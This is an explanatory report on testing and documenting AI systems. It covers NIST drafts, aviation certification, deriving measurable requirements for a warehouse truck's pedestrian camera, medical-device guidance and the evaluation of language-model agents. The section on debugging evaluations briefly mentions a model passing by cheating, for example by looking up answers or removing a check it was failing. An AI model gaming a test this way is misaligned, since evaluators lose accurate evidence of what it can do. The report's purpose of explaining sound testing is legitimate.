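- Robustness: about 73% correct on bagged items.
- Reliability of the result: 95% interval from 95.7% to 97.3%.

If the scale also flags customers, the results for that task get their own entry. The robustness and reliability entries are optional even in the default profile, although the 96.5% is hard to interpret without them. The log of changes to a model is also optional, as is its lineage, the earlier models its developer derived it from. The draft has no field for the acceptance criterion, so readers would learn the score without the pass mark and could not trace the result to the requirement.

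The draft covers only a model's architecture and parameters, not the system around it. Suppose the scale flags a customer whenever the model is at least 90% confident of a mismatch, and a shop manager lowers that threshold to 60%. The scale could then flag many more customers while the model's documentation remained accurate. CADE's *The Center for Democracy & Technology calls for stronger system-level guidance* reports that this advocacy group, commenting on NIST's earlier outline, asked for clearer guidance on documenting whole systems. NIST left systems out because it considers documentation practices at that level less mature and found little literature to build on. That is a fair reason not to standardise a full system description yet, but a weaker one for leaving out settings such as the threshold, which a supplier could list in a few lines.

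In the draft, Amironesei and Dunietz recommend that teams document their work throughout development and share the job among the people who know each part. The contractor's supervisor could have noted in a minute who labelled the 600 photographs, whereas someone writing the whole document just before release might never find out. NIST accepted comments on the draft until 16 September 2026.

### Aircraft software without matching code

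Aviation has the strictest link between requirement and implementation. Under the main standard for aircraft software, DO-178C (ED-12C in Europe), developers trace each requirement to the code that implements it, which reveals any requirements that have not been implemented. They also trace the code back to the requirements, which reveals code that no requirement calls for and that could do something unexpected in flight. If the requirement is to warn the crew when fuel falls below 500 kg, a reviewer can find the code that compares the fuel level with 500 kg and check it.

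No such line exists if the requirement is to recognise a runway in a camera picture. A neural network has weights instead, the learned numbers that scale each signal as it passes through, and no single weight answers to a requirement. A signal that passes through weights of 0.5 and 4 doubles, as does one that passes through 5 and 0.4:

0.5 × 4 = 5 × 0.4 = 2

In many common networks, engineers could make that swap without changing any output, so a reviewer learns nothing from seeing a 4. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation by the SAE International and EUROCAE committee writing a standard for machine learning in aviation, identifies the missing link as a gap in current certification.

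European regulators have replaced it with "learning assurance". Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, quote the definition used by the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). It covers all the planned and systematic actions that show, with adequate confidence, that developers have found and corrected the errors in a learning process. The resulting component must meet its requirements at a specified level of performance, and must generalise well enough to new inputs. In outline, the evidence for a runway detector would build up like this:

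1. Engineers write requirements for the component, including its operating domain, such as paved runways by day, in rain or snow, from up to 5 km away.
2. They turn these into requirements for the data, such as a minimum number of pictures in snow, and check that the datasets are complete and correctly labelled.
3. They record how each model version came about, from the raw data through preparation and training.
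4. They test the finished model on independent data and estimate how much worse it could perform on new inputs.
5. They show that converting the model for the aircraft's computer has not made it worse, and then test it as part of the whole system.

Engineers now trace the requirement to data and test results instead of code. If the detector misses a snowy runway, an engineer can check whether the requirements, the training pictures and the tests included snow. But this evidence only partly replaces the backward link, which lets a reviewer of ordinary code find a function that nobody asked for. Unwanted behavior in a network stays hidden until a test happens to trigger it.

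The estimate in step 4 is harder to obtain than it may sound. With 10,000 independent test pictures, a standard formula gives 95% confidence that:

true error rate ≤ error rate in the test + √(ln 20 ÷ (2 × 10,000)) ≈ error rate in the test + 1.2 percentage points

A detector that failed on 0.5% of the test pictures would therefore fail on at most about 1.7% of new ones, provided that they come from the same conditions. Engineers might hope to avoid the cost of separate test data by using the error rate on the training pictures instead. The simplest formula for that has to allow for every model that training could have produced. A network with a million weights of 32 bits each has 2³²'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ possible versions, and the natural logarithm of that number is about 22 million. With 100,000 training pictures, the margin becomes:

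√(22,000,000 ÷ (2 × 100,000)) ≈ 10.5, or 1,050 percentage points

A guarantee that the error rate is below 1,050% is worthless. More refined theory gives smaller margins, but Bezzecchi and colleagues say applicants typically combine theoretical analysis with extensive testing on varied and difficult data.

Regulators have kept machine learning away from the functions where failure would be most dangerous. EASA will at first accept only models that finish learning from labelled examples before they enter service, and it excludes components at aviation's two highest criticality levels, A and B. The US regulator, the FAA, started with individual projects. For example, it agreed with Collins Aerospace on how to certify a small network that suggests cruising altitudes to pilots, at the low criticality level D. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA worries the planned joint standard focuses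 on the development process at the expense of the finished model. Yet Collins also had to describe its training data and how it collected them, so the two regulators may differ less in practice than in principle. Regulators have reason to check both the process and the model, since a good process cannot prove that a model works and a good test score would help investigators little after a crash.

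That joint standard, ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe, is late. SAE International and EUROCAE were working through about 1,800 comments from a first ballot in August 2025, and planned to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists ED-324 as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026. The first edition will cover only levels C and below.

EASA is writing rules in the meantime. It opened its first consultation on AI in November 2025 and planned a second proposal for 2026 that would apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation (Bailey, 2025, *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation*). EASA has also proposed a new issue of its guidance that extends its technical concepts to reinforcement learning and to operations with no human user present.

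### Gaps in the records

Even a conscientious developer may be unable to review all of its training data. At two seconds a picture, one person could look through 200,000 photographs of fruit in about 111 hours, but five billion pictures collected from the web would take 317 years without a break. The developer can check a random sample instead. This gives a good estimate of how often labels are wrong but, as in testing, is likely to miss rare problems. Under NIST's draft, a developer whose dataset has too many sources to list would instead describe the kinds of source and how a source would have come to be included, for example through a web crawl. That is reasonable, but it will not help a photographer find out whether a particular picture is in the dataset.

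Other gaps come from suppliers. If the scale's maker built its product on a model downloaded from another company, it can trace the training data only as far as that company has published its sources. The company may have legitimate reasons for withholding them, since a list of data sources can show competitors what a firm plans to sell next. In its draft, NIST tells organisations to leave proprietary information out of public documents. For a secret training set, it recommends describing whatever readers are likely to need, but only as far as this suits the provider's objectives, so a reluctant provider can disclose very little.

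The supplier can also hash its complete list of data sources and publish only the hash. If a dispute arises later, the supplier shows the list to an auditor under a confidentiality agreement, and the auditor recalculates the hash. A match proves that the supplier hasn't altered the list since publishing the hash, but not that the original list was accurate.

Privacy limits what the output chain in particular should keep. The bank's log contains people's incomes and debts, and the scale's photographs may show customers' hands or faces. Keeping everything for years would help investigators, but it would also help a thief or an inquisitive employee. Amironesei and Dunietz warn that even gathering information for a document can allow staff to identify people in a dataset without authorisation. A sensible compromise is to delete raw inputs early and keep the times, versions and scores for longer.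 When a developer deletes someone's data on request, it can record the date and the number of items removed, so that an auditor doesn't later take the gap for a mistake.

### Why a record is not an explanation

Suppose none of these gaps exist. The investigator has the photograph of one customer's onions, the exact model, all its training data and the history of every change. She runs the photograph through the model again and gets "avocado" with 93% confidence, just as on Saturday. She could print out each of the millions of multiplications between the picture and the answer and still not know which features of the onions had made the model answer "avocado".

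The training data don't contain the reason in a readable form either. To find out how much one photograph contributed, she could retrain the model without it. At ten hours per run, doing this for each of 200,000 photographs would take 228 years on one machine, and the results might still mislead her. Removing any one of the 90 mislabelled onion photographs would probably change nothing, because the model would learn the same mistake from the other 89.

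With good records, she can remove all 90 photographs at once and retrain the model. Each run takes ten hours, and because training involves some chance, she would need a few runs to see whether those photographs had caused the surge in flags. The supplier could then correct the fault. Explaining to a customer why his own bag of onions was flagged would still require one of the explanation methods covered by the interpretability tests.

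## How does a broad standard become a requirement for one system?

Good records show which requirement a test was checking, but someone has to write that requirement first, and a broad standard gives only general instructions for writing it. Suppose a warehouse company wants trucks that have a driver but also a camera system that detects people in front and applies the brakes. The standard calls for the system to be "robust", which is too general for a tester to check. Getting from that word to a working system takes nine steps, and the standard helps with each, but people have to make the decisions.

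| Step | Decision for the truck | Who decides | What a broad standard contributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad property | The camera keeps finding people when conditions change | The buyer, within the law | Definitions of the properties |
| Intended use and operating domain | Braking for people in indoor aisles, at up to 3 metres a second, in bright or dim light | Buyer and supplier | A duty to write the domain down |
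| Hazards | The truck hits someone the camera missed, or a needless stop tips the load | Safety engineers, with drivers and warehouse staff | A method for rating risks |
| Measurable requirement | The camera misses fewer than 1 in 1,000 people within 10 metres | The buyer, who answers for the risk | Rules for clear wording |
| Metric | Missed encounters ÷ all encounters | Testers | Formulas and reporting rules |
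| Acceptance criterion | Upper 95% limit on the miss rate no higher than 1 in 1,000 | Buyer and supplier, before the test | A duty to fix the value in advance |
| Test plan | Number and mix of encounters | Testers, within the buyer's budget | Techniques for choosing cases |
| Evidence | Test report and design records | An assessor independent of the supplier | The contents of a report |
| Monitoring | Count of misses in daily use | The warehouse and the supplier | Events that trigger a retest |

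### Where the numbers come from

The 10 metres comes from the truck's stopping distance. At 3 metres a second, with half a second to react and braking at 1.5 metres per second squared, the truck needs:

3 × 0.5 + 3² ÷ (2 × 1.5) = 4.5 metres

If a person is 10 metres ahead, the camera has (10 − 4.5) ÷ 3 ≈ 1.8 seconds to trigger the brakes. An encounter therefore begins when someone is in the truck's path between 4.5 and 10 metres away, and it counts as a miss if the camera has not triggered the brakes by 4.5 metres. The camera cannot stop the truck in time if someone steps out from behind a rack 2 metres ahead, so the safety engineers have to deal with that hazard in another way, such as a lower speed limit at corners.

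The 1 in 1,000 comes from the harm that a miss can do. If the warehouse has 20,000 encounters a year, that rate means 20 misses. Suppose the driver fails to brake in 5% of those, and the person fails to jump clear in a tenth of the cases that remain:

20,000 × 0.001 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.1 collisions a year

The managers have to decide whether one collision in ten years is acceptable, because no test can settle that. They should also question the multiplication, because a dark jacket in dim light is hard for the driver to see too. The driver may therefore fail in 25% of the camera's misses. That would mean a collision every two years, and the managers might then ask for a miss rate of 1 in 5,000.

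In its guidebook of February 2025, DoD warns military buyers that comparisons with human performance are hard to establish. A buyer who required the camera to detect people "as well as a human driver" would still have to specify whether that meant the best driver or an average one, and at the start of a shift or the end. DoD also treats the use of AI as a design choice that should not appear in the requirement. The warehouse needs people detected, and a supplier who can do that with a laser scanner should be free to bid.

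### What the test costs

2,995 independent encounters without a miss are enough to show, with 95% confidence, that the miss rate is below 1 in 1,000, by the zero-failure calculation used for measured rates. At three minutes per encounter, with dummies and volunteers in constantly changing positions, the test would take about 150 hours.

But an average can hide a dangerous weakness. If only 2% of encounters involve partly hidden people in dark clothing and dim light, the camera could miss one in 25 of them and still average 0.8 misses per 1,000. The buyer may therefore want the limit to hold separately in each combination of light (bright or dim), clothing (dark or reflective) and obstruction (fully visible or partly hidden). Those are eight combinations:

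8 × 2,995 = 23,960 encounters

That is 1,198 hours, or 30 working weeks. The company can reduce it by changing the warehouse:

| Plan | Encounters | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| All conditions together | 2,995 | 150 |
| Eight combinations separately | 23,960 | 1,198 |
| Everyone wears a reflective vest (four combinations) | 11,980 | 599 |
| Vests and brighter lamps (two combinations) | 5,990 | 300 |

Lamps and vests may well cost less than 900 hours of testing, and they also help the driver. But wearing a vest then becomes a condition of use, so a visiting electrician without one is outside the operating domain.

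The larger test is also harder for a good truck to pass. A camera ten times better than required has a 26% chance of at least one miss in 2,995 encounters and a 91% chance in 23,960. Allowing one miss in each combination lowers the chance of failing the test from 91% to about 50%, but the test grows to roughly 37,900 encounters. The supplier will want to know these figures before signing a contract, since an excellent camera would probably fail a test that allows no misses in any of the eight combinations.

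Adding a second sensor can also reduce the number of test encounters needed. If a laser scanner misses at most 1 person in 100 and the camera at most 1 in 10, and their failures are independent, they miss the same person at most once in 1,000 encounters. Showing those two rates takes only 299 encounters for the scanner and 29 for the camera, all without a miss, although the overall confidence is somewhat lower. This reduction is valid only if the failures are independent, and a person behind a pallet may be invisible to both sensors. DoD points out that if an overseer switches between a learned model and a simpler component, testers must also test the overseer, the simpler component and the connections between them.

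Simulated images cost much less than staged encounters, but DoD cautions that a simulator approved for testing ordinary software needs further checks before anyone uses it for machine learning. A learned model may react to image details that people and older software ignore. The testers could reasonably use simulation to search for weaknesses and run the acceptance test physically.

Gaps in the requirements also change the plan. *Measuring and Influencing Trustworthiness of AI Enabled Systems* (Pomales and Charnetzki, 2025) presents a checklist that the research organisation MITRE developed for the Pentagon's office for developmental testing. Under the checklist, testers test the hardware up to the limits stated in the requirements, or until it fails if no limits are stated. For the truck, if the requirements stated that the camera works down to −5 °C, the testers wouldn't have to find that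 limit themselves in the cold store. If there is a procedure for replacing the model, an expert reviews it. Otherwise, the testers ask for a live demonstration of retraining and reinstalling the model.

### What each property adds to the plan

The eight combinations cover only part of robustness. The plan also needs tests with dust on the lens, with vibration, and with the condensation that forms when a truck leaves the cold store. It should cover deliberate manipulation too. A driver who is tired of needless stops might put tape over the camera, so the testers should check that the truck detects a blocked lens.

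The system's explanations also need to be tested with drivers. A driver needs to see at once what triggered a sudden stop, so the screen shows the camera's picture with a box around whatever the system detected. The requirement might be that in at least 95% of trials, drivers correctly decide within two seconds whether someone is there. As with the supermarket's cashiers, testers should report the results for real people and for false alarms separately.

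Uncertainty matters when the supplier sets the confidence at which the truck brakes. With invented estimates from development data:

| Truck brakes at a confidence of | Misses per 10,000 encounters | Needless stops per shift |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | 2 |
| 0.4 | 1 | 4 |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 11 |

If the contract allows five needless stops per shift, the best setting is 0.4. At 0.5 the camera would also meet the requirement but would have only a 30% chance of getting through 2,995 encounters without a miss. The supplier has to choose the setting before the acceptance test.

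For traceability, the company needs a record that links each encounter to the requirement it tests, the version of the model and the braking setting. From the first update onward, the supplier can use this record to replay the saved recordings through the new model in an afternoon, see which results changed, and stage new encounters where the results look worse. Some new encounters are still necessary, because a supplier who tunes the model on the same recordings year after year will eventually have a model that works well mainly on them.

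### Road vehicles and safety cases

A sector standard can shorten this work. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), or ISO/PAS 8800, has about 15 pages on deriving safety requirements for AI in vehicles, including how to define the range of inputs and design metrics and thresholds. It builds on the older ISO 26262, which covers malfunctions such as a loose camera cable, and ISO 21448, which covers systems that work as designed but are not good enough, such as a camera that fails to recognise a person carrying a large box. Those older standards still cover hazard analysis, so a carmaker should already have its list of hazards when it turns to ISO/PAS 8800.

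The committee concluded that it could not give detailed requirements for reaching an acceptably low risk, even for a single industry, because of the wide range of uses and the pace of change. Instead, each manufacturer writes an assurance argument for its own project and re-evaluates it periodically after the vehicles are on the road. ISO limits the document to series-production road vehicles other than mopeds, so it does not apply to a warehouse truck, but the company could still use the method.

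An assurance argument about safety is usually called a safety case. UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023) describes it as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a product is safe for a particular application in a specified environment. UL 4600 is a standard for products that operate without human supervision, so it would suit a driverless version of the truck. Part of that truck's safety case might look like this:

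- Main claim: the truck stops in time for people in the aisles of warehouse A.
- The camera misses fewer than 1 in 1,000 people in every combination of conditions. Evidence: the test report.
- The brakes stop a loaded truck within 4.5 metres. Evidence: 200 braking tests on dry and wet floors.
- The list of combinations covers everything that happens in the aisles. Evidence: two weeks of video.

The last claim is the weakest, because two weeks of video from June contain no winter coats. Writing out the argument helps an assessor find such a gap, which a table of test scores would not reveal. But UL says the standard has no pass or fail criteria for safety and sets no acceptable level of risk. A company could write a conforming safety case for a truck that misses 1 person in 100, if it argued that the rate was acceptable and the assessor agreed. Much therefore depends on whether assessors will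 reject a well-written argument.

Developers can fill some of the gap with other documents. *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* combines UL 4600 with an ISO document on automated driving that adds risk criteria and validation metrics.

### A standard for one technology

The European draft prEN 18281 covers computer vision in any industry. The European standards body CEN sent it to its national members for comment in March 2026, and its catalogue entry lists publication for March 2027. The draft defines about 40 measures, gives formulas, and specifies the details that testers must report with the measures.

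The truck's buyer needs such definitions, because even "the camera detected the person" is ambiguous. A detection model draws a box around each person, and testers compare it with a box drawn by hand:

intersection over union = area inside both boxes ÷ area inside at least one of them

Testers typically count a detection as correct if this figure is at least 0.5. If the model's box covers only a person's head and shoulders, the figure may be 0.3 and the testers would record a miss, even though the truck would have braked. A surgical robot might need a much tighter match. The draft therefore tells testers to choose metrics based on the setting and the consequences of an error, and warns that a universal metric would be misleading.

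Some of its own measures show why. Detection accuracy combines misses and false alarms:

detection accuracy = people found ÷ (people found + people missed + false alarms)

Suppose 100 people walk past two cameras. The first finds 90 of them and raises 50 false alarms, so it scores 90 ÷ (100 + 50) = 60%. The second finds 70 and raises no false alarms, so it scores 70 ÷ 100 = 70%. The draft describes this measure as particularly useful for tasks such as detecting all pedestrians in autonomous driving, but here the camera that misses three times as many people scores higher. The warehouse should set one limit on misses and another on false alarms.

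The unit of measurement can mislead in the same way. At ten pictures a second, the camera takes about 18 pictures in its 1.8 seconds. One model finds the person in every picture in 99 out of 100 encounters, but in the remaining encounter it misses the person in every picture. Another model misses the person in every tenth picture but never misses a whole encounter. The first model finds people in 99% of pictures and the second in about 90%, but only the second is safe enough for the truck.

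prEN 18281 covers how to define, choose and interpret metrics, but it does not set pass marks. Scores on these metrics describe performance at one time under defined conditions and, according to the draft, do not guarantee stable performance elsewhere. The buyer or a standard for trucks therefore has to specify the operating domain, the hazards and the acceptance criterion.

### Medical devices and military systems

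Regulators can help manufacturers derive specific requirements without writing a standard. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published draft guidance on AI-enabled medical devices in January 2025. The agency asks manufacturers to set their criteria for success before a study and to justify them clinically, for example with published research. Manufacturers should also justify the sample size, give a confidence interval for every estimate, and keep the test data away from the developers. Ideally, the test data come from different hospitals than the development data. The guidance includes an example of skin photographs in which a ruler appears beside the cancers. A model can learn to associate the ruler with cancer, and if the test photographs have rulers too, the mistake is hard to detect.

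The FDA limits the cost of testing many groups. Manufacturers report results by factors such as sex, age, hospital and equipment brand, but they need enough patients for a statistically firm result in a group only if they make a specific claim about that group. Applied to the truck, this would mean spreading the 2,995 encounters over the eight combinations, about 374 in each. If there are no misses, the overall miss rate is below 1 in 1,000, and the rate in each combination is below about 1 in 125. This is much weaker evidence than the full test would give, but it takes 150 hours instead of 1,198. The compromise makes more sense in medicine, where patients with a rare condition are hard to find, than in a warehouse that can stage as many encounters as its budget allows.

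The guidance was still a draft in October 2026. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that finalising it is among the agency's top priorities for the 2027 fiscal year. The FDA has finished a related document, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). Such a plan describes future changes to a model and how the manufacturer will test them, so the agency can agree to them in advance. A truck contract could include a similar list of changes, such as retraining with new uniforms after a test of 3,000 encounters.

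DoD's guidebook offers advice to government test teams and is particularly useful on trade-offs between requirements. A US military requirement often has a minimum value, the "threshold", and a better value that the buyer hopes for, the "objective". DoD expects that measuring AI systems more fully will allow a system to fall short on one requirement and exceed another if the mission still succeeds. For example, a camera that misses 1 person in 800 but detects the others at 14 metres instead of 10 might prevent more collisions than one that only just meets the original requirement. But any failed test can then become a negotiation, so the buyer should write down the acceptable trades before seeing the results.

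The guidebook also qualifies the usual advice to make data representative of real use. When a system has to work in very rare events, DoD considers representative data insufficient and possibly counterproductive. A representative sample of the warehouse's 20,000 yearly encounters might include just two with a person lying on the floor, which is probably the case that matters most. DoD also suggests that buyers could invite bids with different levels of access to the supplier's data. A more expensive truck may be the better purchase if access to its supplier's data saves several hundred hours of testing.

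### Should standards fix the numbers?

None of these documents sets the warehouse's limit of 1 in 1,000, but there are good reasons to want one that does. A company with three trucks has no safety engineers to derive a figure and will probably sign whatever the supplier proposes. With a common limit, it could compare two suppliers directly. An inspector could enforce the limit, whereas rejecting a 200-page argument that the risk is acceptable takes time and expertise that many inspectors lack. A careful supplier would no longer lose contracts to a cheaper rival that had chosen an easier target.

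Regulators do set such numbers when they know the product well. In 2024 the US road-safety regulator issued a rule on automatic emergency braking that requires new cars to detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness, and to brake for them at speeds up to 45 miles an hour. The rule applies to the whole car and leaves the design of the machine-learning model to the manufacturer.

Opponents of fixed numbers point to differences in context. At the same miss rate, a warehouse with 200,000 encounters a year would have ten times as many collisions as one with 20,000. A camera that only sounds a warning does less harm when it fails than one the driver relies on to brake. The FDA faces the same problem with devices based on generative AI, and asked for comments on them in August (FDA, 2026). *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reports that it received hundreds. The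 U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports judging risk by how independently a device acts and how much harm a wrong output would do. The Chamber's members include device makers, who would have to meet any fixed limit, but both criteria are sensible. The agency is also considering a test of competence in place of a general score. PYMNTS's *FDA Weighs Clinician-Style Tests for Generative AI Medical Devices* (2026) reports that some devices might have to show that they can do their intended clinical tasks.

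The other objection is gaming. Suppose a standard sets the limit at 1 in 1,000 but lets the supplier choose the encounters. The camera misses 1 person in 10,000 in easy conditions and 1 in 100 in hard ones. The supplier makes 5% of the encounters hard:

0.95 × 0.0001 + 0.05 × 0.01 ≈ 0.6 per 1,000

In the warehouse, 20% of encounters are hard:

0.8 × 0.0001 + 0.2 × 0.01 ≈ 2.1 per 1,000

The camera passes the test but misses people at twice the permitted rate in use. The case for numerical limits still stands, but a limit is of little use unless the standard also fixes the test conditions. Suppliers will then tune their cameras to those conditions, which an assessor can counter by choosing some of the test encounters on the day.

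Performance limits fit better in a standard for one kind of product, where the task, the conditions and the injuries are much alike. A committee for warehouse trucks could agree on a minimum, and the operator of a busy site could demand more. The committee would need to revise the minimum regularly, because a limit that is demanding for today's cameras may be too easy in three years. A broad standard cannot set one miss rate for every product, but it can set requirements for the evidence, such as a confidence level of at least 95% and separate results for the worst conditions.

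### Does a pass carry over to real use?

External validation means testing a finished model on data from places that had no part in its development. The best-known warning about skipping it comes from a 2021 study by Wong and colleagues. Epic, whose health-record software runs in many US hospitals, had supplied those hospitals with a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Wong and colleagues tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 2,552 of them with sepsis.

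Their main measure was the probability that the model scores a random patient with sepsis higher than a random patient without it. A coin toss would achieve 0.5. Epic had reported between 0.76 and 0.83, and the study found 0.63. With alerts at a score of 6 or more, the model flagged 6,971 stays, of which 843 involved sepsis:

Share of sepsis cases found: 843 ÷ 2,552 ≈ 33%

Share of alerts that were right: 843 ÷ 6,971 ≈ 12%

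Doctors would have received seven false alerts for every correct one, and no alert for two-thirds of the sepsis cases. Epic objected that hospitals were supposed to tune the model before using it. In 2022 it revised the model and advised hospitals to train it on their own data first. Part of the gap may also come from different definitions of sepsis, much as two testers can disagree about what counts as an encounter, but neither explanation helps a hospital that had relied on the published figure.

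A local test can catch a failure of this size without repeating the whole acceptance test. The warehouse company can stage 300 encounters at a new site in 15 hours. If the new site's uniforms make the camera miss 1 person in 50, the test has a 99.8% chance of showing at least one miss. The test is much less useful for detecting a smaller decline. If the camera misses 1 person in 500, which is twice the permitted rate, the chance is only 45%.

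More recent evidence on medical AI in use is more encouraging, at least for breast screening. In 2025 Eisemann and colleagues reported on 463,094 women screened at 12 German sites. Radiologists who used AI found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.7 without it, and recalled slightly fewer women for further tests. The radiologists chose when to use the software, so the groups may have differed in ways that the statistical adjustments missed. The Swedish MASAI trial avoided this problem by randomly assigning more than 105,000 women to screening with or without AI. Its final results, from January 2026, include the rate of cancers found between screenings, some of which the screening had missed. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The difference could be due to chance, but the results are good evidence that screening with AI was no worse. Both studies measured how radiologists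 and software performed together, which a test of the model alone cannot do.

People may also get worse at a task once they have software to help with it. In a 2025 study, Budzyń and colleagues examined colonoscopies performed without AI at four Polish centres. Doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of these examinations before the centres introduced AI, and in 22.4% afterwards. Other changes at the centres could explain some of the fall, but the result should concern the warehouse company, which assumed that drivers fail to brake in only 5% of the camera's misses. If drivers come to rely on the camera and that share rises to 20%, the warehouse can expect 0.4 collisions a year instead of 0.1, even with no change in the camera's performance.

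Monitoring has to cover both the camera and the drivers, and the camera's own log isn't enough, because it doesn't record the people the camera missed. The company could record every time a driver brakes hard without an alert, or compare the camera with a second sensor. It could also agree beforehand on how many misses should raise an alarm. At the permitted rate, there would be an average of 20 misses in 20,000 encounters a year, and 30 or more in only about one year in 45. A count of 30 would therefore be a good reason to take the trucks out of service and test them again. The FDA recommends similar plans but generally doesn't require them for devices it clears for being similar to existing ones, so a hospital that wants monitoring may have to write it into the contract.

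## How do testing standards apply to language models and AI agents?

The warehouse truck has one task, so its buyer can list the conditions it must work in. Nobody can write such a list for a language model, because people can ask it for almost anything. Giving the model a narrower job only partly solves this problem. Suppose the supermarket chain uses an AI agent (a language model that takes actions through software tools) to handle complaints to its online shop. The agent reads messages, looks up orders and issues refunds of up to €50. A message could still be in Polish, concern three orders at once, or consist of a photograph of mouldy strawberries.

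### What changes without a fixed task

Testers could try the scale on combinations of 40 products and a few kinds of light and packaging. Complaints can't be listed as combinations like this, so testers have to sample them. The chain can draw a random sample from last year's messages, but the developer of a general-purpose model has no such population to draw from. A good score on one set of questions is weak evidence of how well the model will handle other kinds.

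The same message can also get different replies. A language model usually chooses each next word partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that some variation remains even at a temperature of zero, for example because the load on a shared server affects how it does the calculations. Testers therefore need to run each message more than once.

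Scoring is harder too. A program can check whether the agent refunded €12.40, but not whether its explanation was true and polite. A person grading 10,000 conversations at one minute each would need 167 hours, so evaluators often use a second language model as the grader, though it also makes mistakes.

Finally, each test result is for one combination of model, instructions, tools and connecting software (the "scaffold"). If the chain rewrites the agent's instructions or connects it to the loyalty-card database, the old results may no longer apply. Some hosting companies also store a model's parameters less precisely to save money, which can make the model worse. A test report has to identify all of these, whereas the scale's report needed only a model version and a camera.

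### Two guides to automated tests

NIST's draft AI 800-2, from January 2026, covers automated benchmarks, in which software gives a model a fixed set of tasks and scores the answers. NIST wrote it mainly for technical staff at organisations that develop, deploy or test AI. In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, published a companion for outside evaluators, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*. The two documents describe much the same steps.

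Evaluators begin with the objective, which for the chain is to decide whether the agent may issue refunds without staff approval. Next they define the construct, the concept they want to measure. Here it might be "settles refund requests according to the shop's rules". The Network asks evaluators to define the construct precisely, list what it excludes, and measure its components separately. The chain would then know whether a wrong refund came from misreading the message or from misapplying the rules.

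Evaluators then choose a benchmark. In τ-bench, a public benchmark, simulated customers ask an airline's agent to change or cancel bookings. This is similar to the chain's task but not identical, and the Network wants evaluators to document such differences. It also advises them to read some of the benchmark's tasks. Rabanser and colleagues report that 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks contained errors, such as wrong answer keys, so an agent could lose marks for handling those tasks correctly.

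The protocol specifies how evaluators present tasks to the model and score the results. The Network insists on the same scoring for every model but is more flexible about prompts. To measure each model's best performance, evaluators may need to give each one different instructions.

Finding those instructions is part of capability elicitation, which means adjusting prompts and settings until the test shows the model's abilities at the level the objective calls for. Too much adjustment can easily inflate the score. If the chain tries 20 wordings on 50 tasks, and each really gives 80% accuracy, the best of the 20 scores will typically be about 90% by luck, provided the scores vary independently. The chosen wording will drop back to 80% on new tasks. The Network therefore recommends three separate sets of tasks: two to five tasks for first experiments, 70–80% of the total for tuning, and 20–30%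 for the final score.

Those shares leave few tasks for the result that matters. With 200 tasks, about 50 would remain for the final score, and the margin at 80% accuracy would be:

1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 50) ≈ 11 percentage points

With all 200, it would be 5.5. The Network notes that the absolute size of the sets matters more than the percentages, and a standard should probably start from the number of tasks needed for the final score.

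For grading, the Network asks evaluators to compare the grader's verdicts with human ones on a representative sample. Suppose this shows that the grader accepts 95% of good replies and 20% of bad ones. Two agents whose replies are good 80% and 60% of the time would score:

0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 20% = 80%

0.6 × 95% + 0.4 × 20% = 65%

The better agent's score is right only because the errors cancel, and the worse agent gains five points. Evaluators can correct for this:

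true share = (measured share − 0.20) ÷ (0.95 − 0.20)

For the worse agent, this gives 0.45 ÷ 0.75 = 60%. The correction fails if the grader's error rates differ between the agents, for instance because it wrongly passes long replies more often and one agent writes longer ones. The human-graded sample should therefore include replies from each agent.

Debugging means looking for results that have the wrong cause. The Network suggests starting with small runs and reading the transcripts, especially of failures. A model may have failed because it refused a harmless request or misunderstood the format. It may also have succeeded by cheating, for example by finding the answers online or removing a check that it was failing.

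The Network does not cover red-teaming, how to build a new test or how to interpret the results, and it refers readers elsewhere for agents and studies of human users. The chain's largest job would be building its own test, since no public benchmark contains its refund rules, and the Network gives no help with that. AI 800-2 is broader. It covers agents, and its third part covers statistical analysis, sharing data and transcripts, and wording claims carefully.

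Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), from Rabanser's group, is the most detailed criticism of AI 800-2. The group objects that the draft concentrates on what models can do and treats repeated runs mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. It argues that repeated runs also measure whether an agent does the same thing each time, which buyers need to know. It also notes that the draft has no instruction for evaluators to record a model's confidence in its own success. Measuring consistency and recording confidence would both be useful additions. NIST took comments until 31 March, and AI 800-2 still appears to be a draft, since the Network's document cites the January version.

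### Reliability across runs

An agent that succeeds 90% of the time may sound dependable. If its runs are independent, the chance that it succeeds eight times running is:

0.9⁸ ≈ 43%

That holds if every task is equally hard for the agent. But an agent that always settles 90% of complaints and never settles the other 10% will succeed eight times in a row on 90% of them. Its average is the same, but it is much easier to manage, because the chain can find out which complaints it fails to settle and send those to staff.

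Real agents can be closer to the second kind. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) describes a small coding agent that attempted 128 tasks eight times each and succeeded in about 19.5% of all runs. If every run had the same independent chance of success, the agent would almost certainly have solved no task all eight times, and would have failed all eight runs on about 18% of tasks. Instead, it solved 10 tasks every time, 35 some of the time and 83 (65%) never. A report should therefore give the number of tasks an agent solves always, sometimes and never, which takes one line and requires no assumption about independence.

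Researchers usually summarise repeated runs with two measures. The first, written pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k do. If a model gets a question right in five of six runs, there are 15 ways to choose four of the six, and five of them avoid the failure:

pass@4 = 100%

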